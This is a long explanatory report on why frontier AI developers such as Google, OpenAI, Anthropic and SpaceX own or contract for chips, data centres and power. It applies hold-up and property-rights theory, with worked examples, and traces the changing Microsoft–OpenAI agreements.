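# Why frontier AI developers vertically integrate, and what it means for the concentration of power

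## What do frontier AI developers depend on, and what counts as vertical integration?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are examples, as is SpaceX, the rocket company, which absorbed the developer xAI in February 2026. To train and sell a model, a developer needs chips, buildings, electricity, data, software and a way to reach customers. It can pay other firms for each of these or do the work itself. Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it owns successive stages of production, such as chips, models and applications.

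A developer that owns its suppliers may have lower costs, since its engineers can design the parts to work together. It also depends on fewer outside suppliers, and a supplier that can refuse to sell has some influence over what the developer does.

### The production chain

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI industry, describes the deployed model as the last link in a supply chain that runs back through data centres and chips to electricity and refined minerals. Upstream means towards the minerals, and downstream means towards the final user.

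Far upstream, AI developers depend on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs most of them, and had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Other companies manufacture the chips. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, found that only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea could make the most advanced accelerators, and that only ASML of the Netherlands could supply the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon.

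Data centres house, cool and connect the chips and supply them with a great deal of electricity. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would lease a campus in Ohio with about eight gigawatts of computing equipment. By the OECD's rule of thumb, one megawatt is what about 800 American homes use, so the equipment would use as much electricity as 6.4 million homes. The landlord, SB Energy, plans to build a power plant and transmission lines for the site, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The industry refers to chips, data centres and power together as compute.

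Cloud providers own data centres and rent out capacity in them, along with the software to manage it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business. A developer with no data centre of its own can train and run its models in theirs.

Training data is the text, images, audio, video and code that a model learns from. Much of it comes from the public web, but developers also pay people to write and label examples. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that have used Scale AI, a firm that organises such labelling. In 2025 Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale AI, so the other three had a supplier partly owned by a competitor.

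Programming tools are used both upstream and downstream of AI models. Engineers build models with frameworks such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, and adapt them to Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's CUDA software. Downstream, programmers of all kinds write software with coding assistants such as Cursor or OpenAI's Codex, which pass the work to a model.

Training a model takes compute, data and algorithms, and each use of the trained model, called inference, takes more compute. Applications such as ChatGPT let ordinary people use the model. Distribution is how an application reaches people. Google can place its models in Search, Microsoft in Windows, Meta in WhatsApp and Instagram, and SpaceX in the social network X, which came with xAI. A developer without such products has to win each customer itself or sell through another company's platform, as Anthropic does when Amazon offers its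 Claude models to cloud customers.

Describing the industry as a chain is a simplification. According to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure*, SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a company it competes with in models. Cen and colleagues therefore treat the industry as a network. They started from 36 model providers, collected public documents in English from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from them. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links.

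The compute part of the network includes 740 companies, but its links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares of them. For models, the equivalent number is about 28, out of 1,204 companies. These figures count reported relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would be even more concentrated.

### From spot purchase to ownership

Between buying an input on the open market and owning its maker lie several intermediate arrangements.

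The loosest tie between a buyer and a supplier is the spot purchase, in which the buyer pays the current price and owes nothing further after delivery. A software firm buys this way when it pays a developer for each request to a model. Under a long contract, the two sides fix quantities and terms for years ahead; OpenAI's Ohio lease runs for 20 years. Exclusivity binds more tightly, because one party agrees not to deal with anyone else for that input. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft's Azure was OpenAI's only cloud provider. A minority stake gives the buyer a share of the supplier's profits and perhaps some say in its decisions, but not control. In a joint venture, two or more firms set up a separate company and run it together. The tightest tie is full ownership, in which one firm buys a supplier or builds the capacity itself and can then decide whatever a contract would have left open.

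Quasi-integration is close control without full ownership, through long contracts, exclusivity, prepayment or minority stakes. Aguirre defines it more narrowly, as a minority stake or a partnership with exclusivity clauses on key inputs. Much of the AI industry seems to be quasi-integrated. Cen and colleagues found that partnerships were the most common links, followed by the supply of goods or services and by investments, while outright ownership was much less common. Partnerships may be somewhat overrepresented because the search looked for words such as "partnership" and "alliance" (though also for "acquisition" and "merger"), and because companies like to announce them.

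One project can occupy several points on the scale at once. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the Ohio campus. Nvidia is buying a stake in SB Energy, and the site will host only Nvidia equipment. TechDefused's *OpenAI and SoftBank commit $1bn to SB Energy* describes how OpenAI had earlier agreed to invest in SB Energy when it leased a site in Texas. OpenAI will own neither campus, and how far it controls them depends on the leases.

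Firms can also integrate backward, towards their suppliers, or forward, towards their customers. OpenAI (2026) integrated backward in June when it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip of its own design that it described as part of a "full-stack" strategy. SpaceX integrated forward in the same month by acquiring Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Anysphere had itself been integrating backward by adapting an openly available model, Kimi K2.5, into one of its own so that it could send fewer requests to the frontier developers.

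A horizontal merger, by contrast, joins rivals at the same stage and so removes a competitor directly. Some mergers are hard to classify. Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind looks horizontal because it brought together two groups of AI researchers, but Aguirre treats it as vertical, arguing that the key to the deal was the computing power Google could provide. SpaceX's merger with xAI is hard to classify for a different reason, since rockets and language models were hardly successive stages of production at the time.

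### The baseline of 2024

Aguirre's May 2024 working paper gives the clearest picture of the industry before the recent wave of deals. It covers 25 companies and the 300 relationships between them. Those 300 are every possible pair, so the figure doesn't show how many deals existed.

Aguirre sorted the companies into five markets: lithography machines, chip manufacture, chip design, cloud services and AI models. Nine of the 25 were active in more than one. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon each designed chips, sold cloud services and built models, though Amazon was at the frontier only in cloud. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared only in the market for models, and OpenAI had no data centres at all. These younger companies were tied to the larger ones mostly through quasi-integration. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and had exclusive access to the parameters of its GPT-3 and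 GPT-4 models, while Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing capacity.

Companies in the chip industry also bought suppliers or stakes in them. ASML had bought Cymer, which made the light sources for its machines, and 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that made the optics. ASML's three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, had bought a combined 23 per cent of ASML in 2012 to help pay for the next generation of machines. Aguirre saw such deals as a return to vertical integration. The semiconductor industry had moved away from it from roughly the 1950s to the 2000s, as companies that only designed chips left manufacturing to specialists such as TSMC.

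The study is a limited baseline because it leaves out Chinese companies and companies worth less than a billion dollars, and it sets the frontier at models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a level developers passed long ago. Aguirre also calls the market boundaries provisional.

### Who owns what in late 2026

The table below shows how seven companies mainly handle each stage. "Owns" means the company does the work itself or through a subsidiary. "Contracts" covers leases, long agreements and partnerships, "Buys" means purchase from an outside maker, and "Mixed" means the company does part itself and relies on others for the rest. Programming assistants count as applications. The table omits power and training data because companies disclose too little about them for a fair comparison.

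| Company | Chip design | Chip manufacture | Data centres and cloud | Model | Applications | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mixed | Buys | Owns | Owns | Owns | Owns |
| OpenAI | Mixed | Buys | Contracts | Owns | Owns | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Contracts | Buys | Contracts | Owns | Owns | Mixed |
| SpaceX | Buys | Buys | Owns | Owns | Owns | Owns |
| Meta | Mixed | Buys | Owns | Owns | Owns | Owns |
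| Microsoft | Mixed | Buys | Owns | Mixed | Owns | Owns |
| Amazon | Mixed | Buys | Owns | Mixed | Owns | Owns |

The evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips and cloud arrangements comes from the companies' own announcements. The other five rows rely on TechTalks, a technology blog, and on Aguirre's older classification, so they deserve less confidence. SpaceX's chip entries have the weakest support, because TechTalks says the company controls its infrastructure "from the ground up" but doesn't name a SpaceX chip. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, offers some support for the general picture. It divided the industry into five layers and used a language model to read the annual reports of the largest listed American firms. Those firms operated in about two layers each in the early 2000s and in three to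 four by 2020–24.

Google and OpenAI are marked "mixed" in the chip column because they design their own chips but still depend on suppliers. Google has developed its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom since 2016, and heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* reports a new agreement between the two that runs to 2031. OpenAI also relies on Broadcom to turn its design into a working product, and TSMC makes the chip, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

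The companies that made only models in 2024 have changed the most since then. xAI, which Aguirre placed below the frontier, now belongs to a group that owns the Colossus supercomputer, a social network and a leading coding assistant. OpenAI designs a chip, and Microsoft is likely to buy 40 per cent of the output, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. That would make OpenAI a supplier to the company that once supplied all its computing. Anthropic has changed the least of these companies. It uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and names Amazon as its main training partner and cloud provider in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic has also begun to design a chip.

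Frontier AI developers do not own everything they depend on. None of the seven makes its own advanced chips, and OpenAI has, if anything, moved away from owning data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, said the Ohio deal sealed a "pivot from building to renting compute". At a site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft has also loosened. By April 2026, one of the articles that Cen and colleagues collected described it as "transactional, not exclusive".

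The same company may own one stage, rent the next and buy a third from a competitor, and any explanation of vertical integration has to account for that unevenness. It also has to explain why companies integrate when they could buy instead. Nvidia would have sold OpenAI more chips, and SpaceX's programmers could have subscribed to Cursor. Economists' best-known explanation is hold-up, the leverage a partner gains once a company has made an investment that would lose much of its value with any other partner. The remaining questions are whether this explanation fits AI, and which suppliers lose influence over a developer when it starts to own what it used to buy from them.

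## Why would a firm own a supplier instead of signing a contract with it?

Hold-up helps explain why firms exist at all, an older question in economics. In textbook theory, prices coordinate production. If one company can make a component more cheaply than another, the second buys it from the first, and neither needs to own the other. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase observed that a worker inside a company changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays more. He wanted to know why anyone would replace prices with orders.

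Coase argued that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate a contract for each purchase. One long contract in place of many short ones saves some of this work, but the longer a contract runs, the less the buyer knows in advance about what it will need. The two sides therefore agree only on the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer settles the details later. Once a buyer directs the supplier's work in this way, Coase thought, the relationship may have become a firm. He expected this to happen more with labour than with goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

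Coase also had to explain why one giant firm doesn't run everything. He supposed that the costs of managing rise as a firm takes on more activities and its managers make more mistakes. A company should then grow until organising one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. This is hard to dispute or test, because an economist can find some cost of contracting behind any merger after the fact. To be testable, the theory needed a way to tell in advance which transactions would be costly.

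### Specific investments

In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), the American economist Oliver Williamson compared transactions by three features: how uncertain the future is, how often the two sides trade, and how specific their investments are. This last feature, asset specificity, is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to use it with a different trading partner. For example, a mould for one company's product loses nearly all its value, while a delivery van loses almost none.

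Williamson listed several kinds of specificity in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). A plant built next door to its customer to save on transport and storage is site-specific, because nobody can move it afterwards. Special-purpose equipment, such as the dies that press the body panels of one model of car, is physically specific. Human specificity lies in skills. Williamson's 1979 article borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new lamp-bulb machine in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. Dedicated assets may be ordinary, but the supplier has installed so much capacity for one large customer that it would struggle to sell the output to anyone else. An investment has temporal specificity when a delay would cost so much that the partners cannot wait for a replacement.

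Specificity reduces competition once a deal is under way. Many suppliers may compete for the contract at the start, but after the winner has built a special plant or learned how the customer works, the customer cannot switch cheaply and the supplier cannot easily sell to others. Each then faces something like a monopolist.

Being tied to one supplier would do little harm if the contract settled everything, but Williamson argued that every complex contract is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out some future events or covers them in terms no court could enforce. A clause in which both sides promise to behave responsibly when something unexpected happens doesn't solve this, because no court could enforce it and some people lie. So whenever circumstances change and one side proposes an adjustment, the other can bargain for a larger share of the gain, and useful changes may take a lot of haggling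 or never be proposed. The more uncertain the future is, the more often this happens. If neither side has made an investment specific to the relationship, they can avoid this by parting.

The effect of frequent trade is less clear. Williamson thought that only recurring trade could justify the expense of a special arrangement such as common ownership. The economist Peter Klein pointed out in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics* (2006) that frequent trade can also make ownership unnecessary, because two firms that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to maintain a reputation for fairness.

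### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, calculated how much a firm could take from a partner that had already invested in their deal. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day over its life and $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best publisher would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to a little over $3,500, and the printer will still be better off accepting than looking for another customer.

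The $2,000 difference is the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's value that exists only within the present relationship. (Klein and colleagues use "quasi-rent" a little more broadly and call this the "appropriable" part.) Cutting the payment in this way is called hold-up. The printer can do it too, by inventing a breakdown and demanding more than $5,500 from a publisher who has no other press for tomorrow's edition. Neither side needs to be a monopolist in the usual sense, because hold-up is possible even if a hundred printers wanted the job at the start.

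Klein and colleagues thought this could explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't. A newspaper has to be printed on time and nearby, but a book is less urgent and can be printed anywhere in the United States. Magazines fall in between, and their publishers tend to use outside printers on long contracts.

Hold-up can also stop a worthwhile project before it starts. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and is worth 130 to the AI developer it suits but only 60 to anyone else. Building it would create a gain of 30, which the two sides might split equally by agreeing on a price of 115. But once the data centre is standing, the builder has spent its 100 and could get only 60 elsewhere, so the developer can reopen the terms. If they split the quasi-rent of 70 (the difference between 130 and 60) equally, the builder gets 60 plus 35, or 95. A builder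 who foresees this loss of 5 won't build, so the developer goes without the data centre because it couldn't be trusted to pay the agreed price.

The result depends on what the data centre is worth to others. With an equal split, the builder receives the average of its value to the developer and its value elsewhere. If another tenant would pay 70 instead of 60, the builder would get 100 and break even. Hold-up may therefore be a greater risk for a cheap building that suits a single tenant than for an expensive one that many tenants want.

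### Remedies short of ownership

If the developer owned the data centre, it would have no outside builder to squeeze. But an enforceable contract at 115 would solve the problem just as well, without a merger. Enforcement takes time, though. In the 1970s Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Klein and colleagues reported that nearly three years later the courts had still not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who settled had accepted much less than their contracts entitled them to. They noted that the default may not have been opportunistic, since the parties may have expected to share such risks. Even so, a publisher or a developer in a hurry may give in long before a court can help.

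The developer can also pay in advance. If it makes a nonrefundable payment of 10 before construction, the builder ends up with 105 and goes ahead, while the developer still gains 25. Any advance payment between 5 and 35 leaves neither side worse off than if nothing were built. But the developer then risks the builder stalling once it has the money.

An equity stake works in a similar way. Suppose the developer buys a fifth of the building company, pays a fifth of the cost, and leaves the other owners to bargain over the rent. The other owners put in 80. Their share of the data centre would be worth 48 without a deal, and a deal gives them 35 more, for a total of 83, so they profit from building. In this example, even a stake of an eighth would be enough. The developer shares the cost before the bargaining starts and gets back part of any rent it pays.

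Either side can also keep other partners available. A developer can pay a second supplier to stand ready, and a builder can choose a design that other tenants would want. Williamson says in his Nobel lecture that the second option usually means a worse product. Suppose a more ordinary data centre, also costing 100, would be worth 120 to the developer and 90 to others. The builder would expect to receive 105, so it would build. The gain would be 20 instead of 30, so the risk of hold-up would still cost the two sides 10, even though nobody had broken a promise. Klein and colleagues saw spare equipment, larger inventories and less specialised machines as costs of this kind.

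Finally, concern for its reputation can keep a firm from cheating a partner. The developer who forces the price down from 115 to 95 gains 20 once. If builders would then refuse to work with it, and it expects future projects to bring it more than 20 in today's money, it should keep its word. Klein and colleagues described firms that pay a partner more than its costs so that the partner has something to lose by cheating. These incentives weaken as the relationship nears its end, because a partner who knows that a deal is the last has no future business to protect. If both sides know it, they may not trust each other in the deal before that either.

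All these remedies cost more as the quasi-rent grows, because a larger quasi-rent makes cheating more tempting. Klein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the costs of ownership do not rise in the same systematic way. Their prediction that firms will own highly specific assets and contract for the rest depends on that assumption.

### What ownership changes

Owning a supplier doesn't end disputes with it. Its managers can still neglect the equipment or quarrel with head office, and Klein and colleagues conceded that contracting problems also arise within firms. So what does a firm gain by buying a supplier?

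In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart argue that owning a supplier gives a firm residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A lease might specify the rent and the power supply but not who may use spare capacity in the fifth year. If the matter comes up, the owner decides. The two sides have to bargain over whatever the contract does not cover, and the owner can do more with the asset if they fail to agree. The owner therefore has a stronger bargaining position and more reason to make investments that depend on the asset. The other side loses these rights and the advantages that come with them.

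Suppose a developer and a supplier run a data centre together. The developer can spend 20 adapting its software to the site, which adds 36 to the joint value, or 28 if the developer owns the site and continues without the supplier. The supplier can spend 20 improving operations, which adds 30 to the joint value, or 24 if the supplier owns the site and continues without the developer. If they split, a party that doesn't own the site gets nothing from its investment. They cannot write the investments into the contract, and they bargain as equals, so each gets what it could have had alone plus half of the extra value from cooperating.

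If the developer owns the site, it gets 28 from its investment plus half of the remaining 8, or 32 in total, so it spends the 20. The supplier would get only half of the 30 from its own investment, so it doesn't invest. If the supplier owns the site, it gets 24 from its investment plus half of the remaining 6, or 27 in total, so it invests. The developer would then get only half of the 36 from its own investment, so it doesn't invest.

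| Owner of the site | Developer's return on spending 20 | Supplier's return on spending 20 | Who invests | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 32 | 15 | Developer | 16 |
| Supplier | 18 | 27 | Supplier | 10 |
| Both, each with a veto | 18 | 15 | Neither | 0 |
| Either, with an enforceable contract on both investments | Set by contract | Set by contract | Both | 26 |

The developer should own the site here, and the two can agree on a sale. If the supplier owns the site, the supplier makes 7 and the developer makes 3. If the developer owns it, the supplier makes 4 and the developer makes 12. The developer gains 9 from buying and the supplier loses 3, so any premium between 3 and 9 above the site's ordinary price leaves both better off. Together they still make 10 less than the best possible result, because the supplier has stopped improving operations. Joint ownership gives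 the worst result in this example.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the argument to employees. A company that owns a supplier can dismiss its manager and keep everything else, whereas a company that buys a service from the supplier can only stop dealing with the whole firm, including its managers, workers and equipment. Owning machines and buildings therefore gives a company power over the people who need them for their work, which affects how hard those people try and what skills they acquire.

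Economists call this approach the property rights theory. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that the Hart and Moore model, taken literally, can explain only why individuals own assets, not why firms do. That is a problem when the theory is applied to a company with thousands of shareholders, since the people who own it are not the people who adapt its software. Williamson disagreed with the theory on a different point. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides bargain smoothly once they have invested, and the only loss comes from investments they did not make. Williamson thought the haggling itself caused much of the loss, and he criticized economists who assumed otherwise.

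Williamson argued that integration weakens a supplier because the buyer cannot make an enforceable promise to leave it alone except when stepping in would make both better off. If such a promise could be enforced, a merged company would never do worse than two separate ones, and we would expect one company to run the whole economy. In practice, the buyer controls the accounts after the merger and can move profits to its own side by changing the depreciation or the internal prices. The supplier's managers no longer own the equipment, so they may take less care of it, and it may be a long time before anyone notices. Williamson thought businesspeople often understand these problems without any theory and take them into account before they buy.

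### General Motors and Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up comes from the car industry, and economists still disagree about whether it happened. By 1919 car makers were moving from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required special stamping machines. General Motors (GM) signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body and, to encourage it to invest, agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. That left GM open to overcharging, so the contract limited the price to Fisher's costs, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6 per cent. Fisher could not charge GM more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, or more than the market average, and disputes over the price had to go to arbitration.

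Klein and colleagues believed these precautions failed. Demand for closed bodies grew far faster than anyone had expected, and by 1924 they made up more than 65 per cent of GM's production. GM thought it was paying too much, since Fisher was now making many more bodies per dollar of equipment. It also wanted Fisher to build plants next to its own assembly plants, and Fisher refused. In 1924 GM began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher, and completed the merger in 1926.

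In the version that economists usually tell, Fisher also made bodies inefficiently on purpose, because the price formula rewarded higher costs. A machine that cut the cost of labour and materials for a body from $100 to $80 would have lowered the permitted price from $117.60 to $94.08 and Fisher's margin from $17.60 to $14.08. Fisher would also have had to pay the interest on the machine out of that margin.

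Coase never accepted this explanation. According to Brooks (2016), in *The holdup game*, Coase told a conference at Yale in 1987 that he had considered whether GM was motivated by Fisher's opportunism and rejected the idea, because firms could generally deal with such threats by contract. Brooks suggests that Coase's scepticism did much to make the story famous. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, defended hold-up as an extension of Coase's own theory. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called the story "factually incorrect". GM already owned 60 per cent of Fisher and bought the remaining 40 per cent in 1926. Coase also argued that Fisher had not put its plants in the wrong places or chosen wasteful methods.

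Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber found trust rather than opportunism between the companies before the merger, and thought GM wanted to coordinate production and inventories better. Helper, MacDuffie and Sabel suggested instead that common ownership helped the two companies learn from each other, according to a summary in *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (Organizations and Markets, 2006).

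*Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), a blog post by Peter Klein, quotes a paper in which Benjamin Klein cited new evidence that Fisher had held up GM in 1922 and still maintained that GM bought Fisher because of the holdup.

GM's 60 per cent stake weakens Klein's account less than it seems to. Klein and colleagues mentioned it in a 1978 footnote and argued that the brothers stayed in control regardless. The terms of the agreement support them for the early years. The paper *Contracting on Time* notes that the Fishers received half of the voting rights for five years, so until 1924 GM had most of the shares but not most of the votes. But if GM could outvote the brothers after that, it hardly needed the remaining 40 per cent to overrule them about where to build plants. Hold-up may explain some of the friction in 1922, but it explains the 1926 purchase less well, and better coordination seems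 at least as likely a motive for that purchase.

### Evidence from larger samples

One disputed merger can't settle the matter, but economists have tested the theory in many industries. In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) used a statistical model of yes-or-no choices to study which components GM and Ford made for themselves. A supplier that helps develop a new part gains know-how that its rivals lack, which makes it expensive for the car maker to switch. Monteverde and Teece concluded that the two companies were more likely to make a component in-house when development work would give a supplier this kind of advantage, according to the text reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022). The result fits Williamson's idea of human specificity better than the usual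 example of giant machines.

By 2006 there were more than 800 tests of Williamson's theory, and he reported in his Nobel lecture that they broadly supported it. Lafontaine and Slade surveyed the broader evidence on vertical integration in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007). They pointed out that in the United States, transactions inside firms are worth roughly as much as transactions in markets, although economists have studied markets far more.

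Many of these studies find that firms integrate more often where contracting looks difficult. This evidence is useful but limited, partly because companies choose their investments and contracts together. A company that has already decided to own a plant may be more willing to make it specialised. Few studies check whether integration improved productivity or investment. Most also provide little evidence about Grossman and Hart's theory, in which the important question is whose investment matters more. In the data-centre example, both sides make specific investments, so measuring specificity alone would not show which should own the site.

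Some of the clearest tests come from the coal industry. Power stations and mines often depend on each other, because a utility may design a boiler for one type of coal or build a power station beside a mine. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities and found strong evidence that the two sides signed longer contracts when relationship-specific investments were more important.

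Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, found mostly similar results in a coal region of the western United States. Contracts tended to be longer where generating units were specialised or mines had invested in reserves, but shorter where there was dedicated capacity, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed the problem of cause and effect by studying the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. These made some utilities' investments less specific to their coal suppliers, for reasons unrelated to their contracts. Kacker compared changes in these utilities' contracts with changes in other utilities' contracts over the same period, and found wide support for the theory.

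The coal studies are the best evidence that specificity shapes how firms deal with each other, but they measure the length and design of contracts rather than ownership. Joskow's utilities had made the kind of specific investments that should worry them, and they protected themselves with longer contracts instead of buying the mines. The theoretical case for ownership has also become less simple. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration*, which reconsiders Williamson's hypothesis, shows that very specific assets can even favour staying separate when the parties' other options matter and they make several kinds of investment. A firm with a highly specific investment therefore has good reason to want protection from its supplier, but whether it should buy the supplier depends on how well a contract would work and what the supplier would stop doing once owned.

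## Does the risk of hold-up explain the move into compute?

Developers' deals for chips, buildings and power offer a rough test of hold-up theory, because these assets differ greatly in how specific they are to one partner. If developers integrate to protect themselves from suppliers, they should own the assets that would lose most of their value with another partner and rent the others.

### How specific is each asset?

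Graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose accelerators that Nvidia and AMD design, are probably the least specific. Most AI developers have software that runs on Nvidia's GPUs, so an owner who loses one tenant can look for another. SpaceX, for example, described in its share prospectus training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting out capacity there to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). An idle GPU still costs its owner money, because an unused hour of computing can't be sold later, but that doesn't tie the owner to any particular customer.

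Custom chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, tie a developer more closely to a supplier because engineers have to adapt the developer's software to each design, and that work is worth little if the supplier stops selling the chip. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that decides which chips do which work. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment". Like the spare equipment that Klein and colleagues described, this investment lets the company leave any one supplier.

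A data centre is site-specific in Williamson's sense because nobody can move it, but another tenant may want it just as much. A building leased today can also hold whichever chips are available when construction finishes (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Power plants are harder to reuse. Some of Anthropic's planned sites rely on their own gas-fired generators, and the owner of such a plant would have few alternatives if Anthropic stopped paying. Anthropic's contracts vary roughly as the theory predicts. Its leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20. Those agreements require Anthropic to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's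 payments for power.

Lenders' requirements could also explain the long contracts. A gas plant lasts decades longer than a chip, and a lender might insist on a 20-year tenant for anything that takes 20 years to pay off, even if many other tenants wanted it. We can't tell from a contract's length whether the risk of hold-up or a lender's requirement explains it.

Capacity reserved for one large customer is a dedicated asset in Williamson's sense, and Amazon has a good deal of it. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19 per cent of the orders that Amazon's cloud business has yet to fulfil. Anthropic depends on the arrangement too. It buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so replacing a supplier that withdrew would take a long time.

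### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two formed what Microsoft (2019) called an exclusive computing partnership. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, they agreed to build new supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI agreed to move its services there. Both companies were making investments specific to the relationship, because OpenAI was adapting its work to Azure and Microsoft was building machines around OpenAI's needs.

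OpenAI and Microsoft could not have written a contract that described the technology they hoped to create. They dealt with the largest unknown through a clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The clause would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI itself could declare that it had achieved AGI, and until October 2025 no outside panel had to confirm the declaration. A court would have struggled to decide whether a given model qualified. In Grossman and Hart's terms, OpenAI held something close to a residual control right, which mattered more as Microsoft built more of its products on OpenAI's models.

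In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said the main terms would remain in place until 2030. It could use OpenAI's models in products such as its assistant Copilot, and the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send requests to its models, ran only on Azure. But Microsoft now had less control over where OpenAI got its own computing. OpenAI was starting Stargate, a data-centre project with other partners, and Microsoft had only a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere.

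The two companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and afterwards held about 27 per cent of it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. It also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and offer its non-API products on any cloud.

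OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032, including models OpenAI builds after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

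The panel filled a gap of the kind that Grossman and Hart's theory describes by having outsiders judge an event that OpenAI alone could previously announce. The agreement also protected each side's existing investments. Microsoft could keep building products on OpenAI's models for seven more years, and it had a large, firm order to build data centres for. OpenAI could look for capacity elsewhere without asking Microsoft first.

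Four months later, a new deal strained these terms. Marketing Edge, a trade publication drawing on Reuters, reported that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business would also become the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

On the day OpenAI announced its new funding, it published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their agreement had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, the definition of AGI stayed the same, and OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure. Azure would also host every "stateless" request to OpenAI's models, meaning one that the server answers without keeping a record of earlier requests, even if the request came through Amazon. The statement left open who could host services that do keep such a record.

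According to Marketing Edge, the Amazon deal caused legal tension between Microsoft and OpenAI, and they amended their agreement again to address it. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI will still release products first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what the products need.

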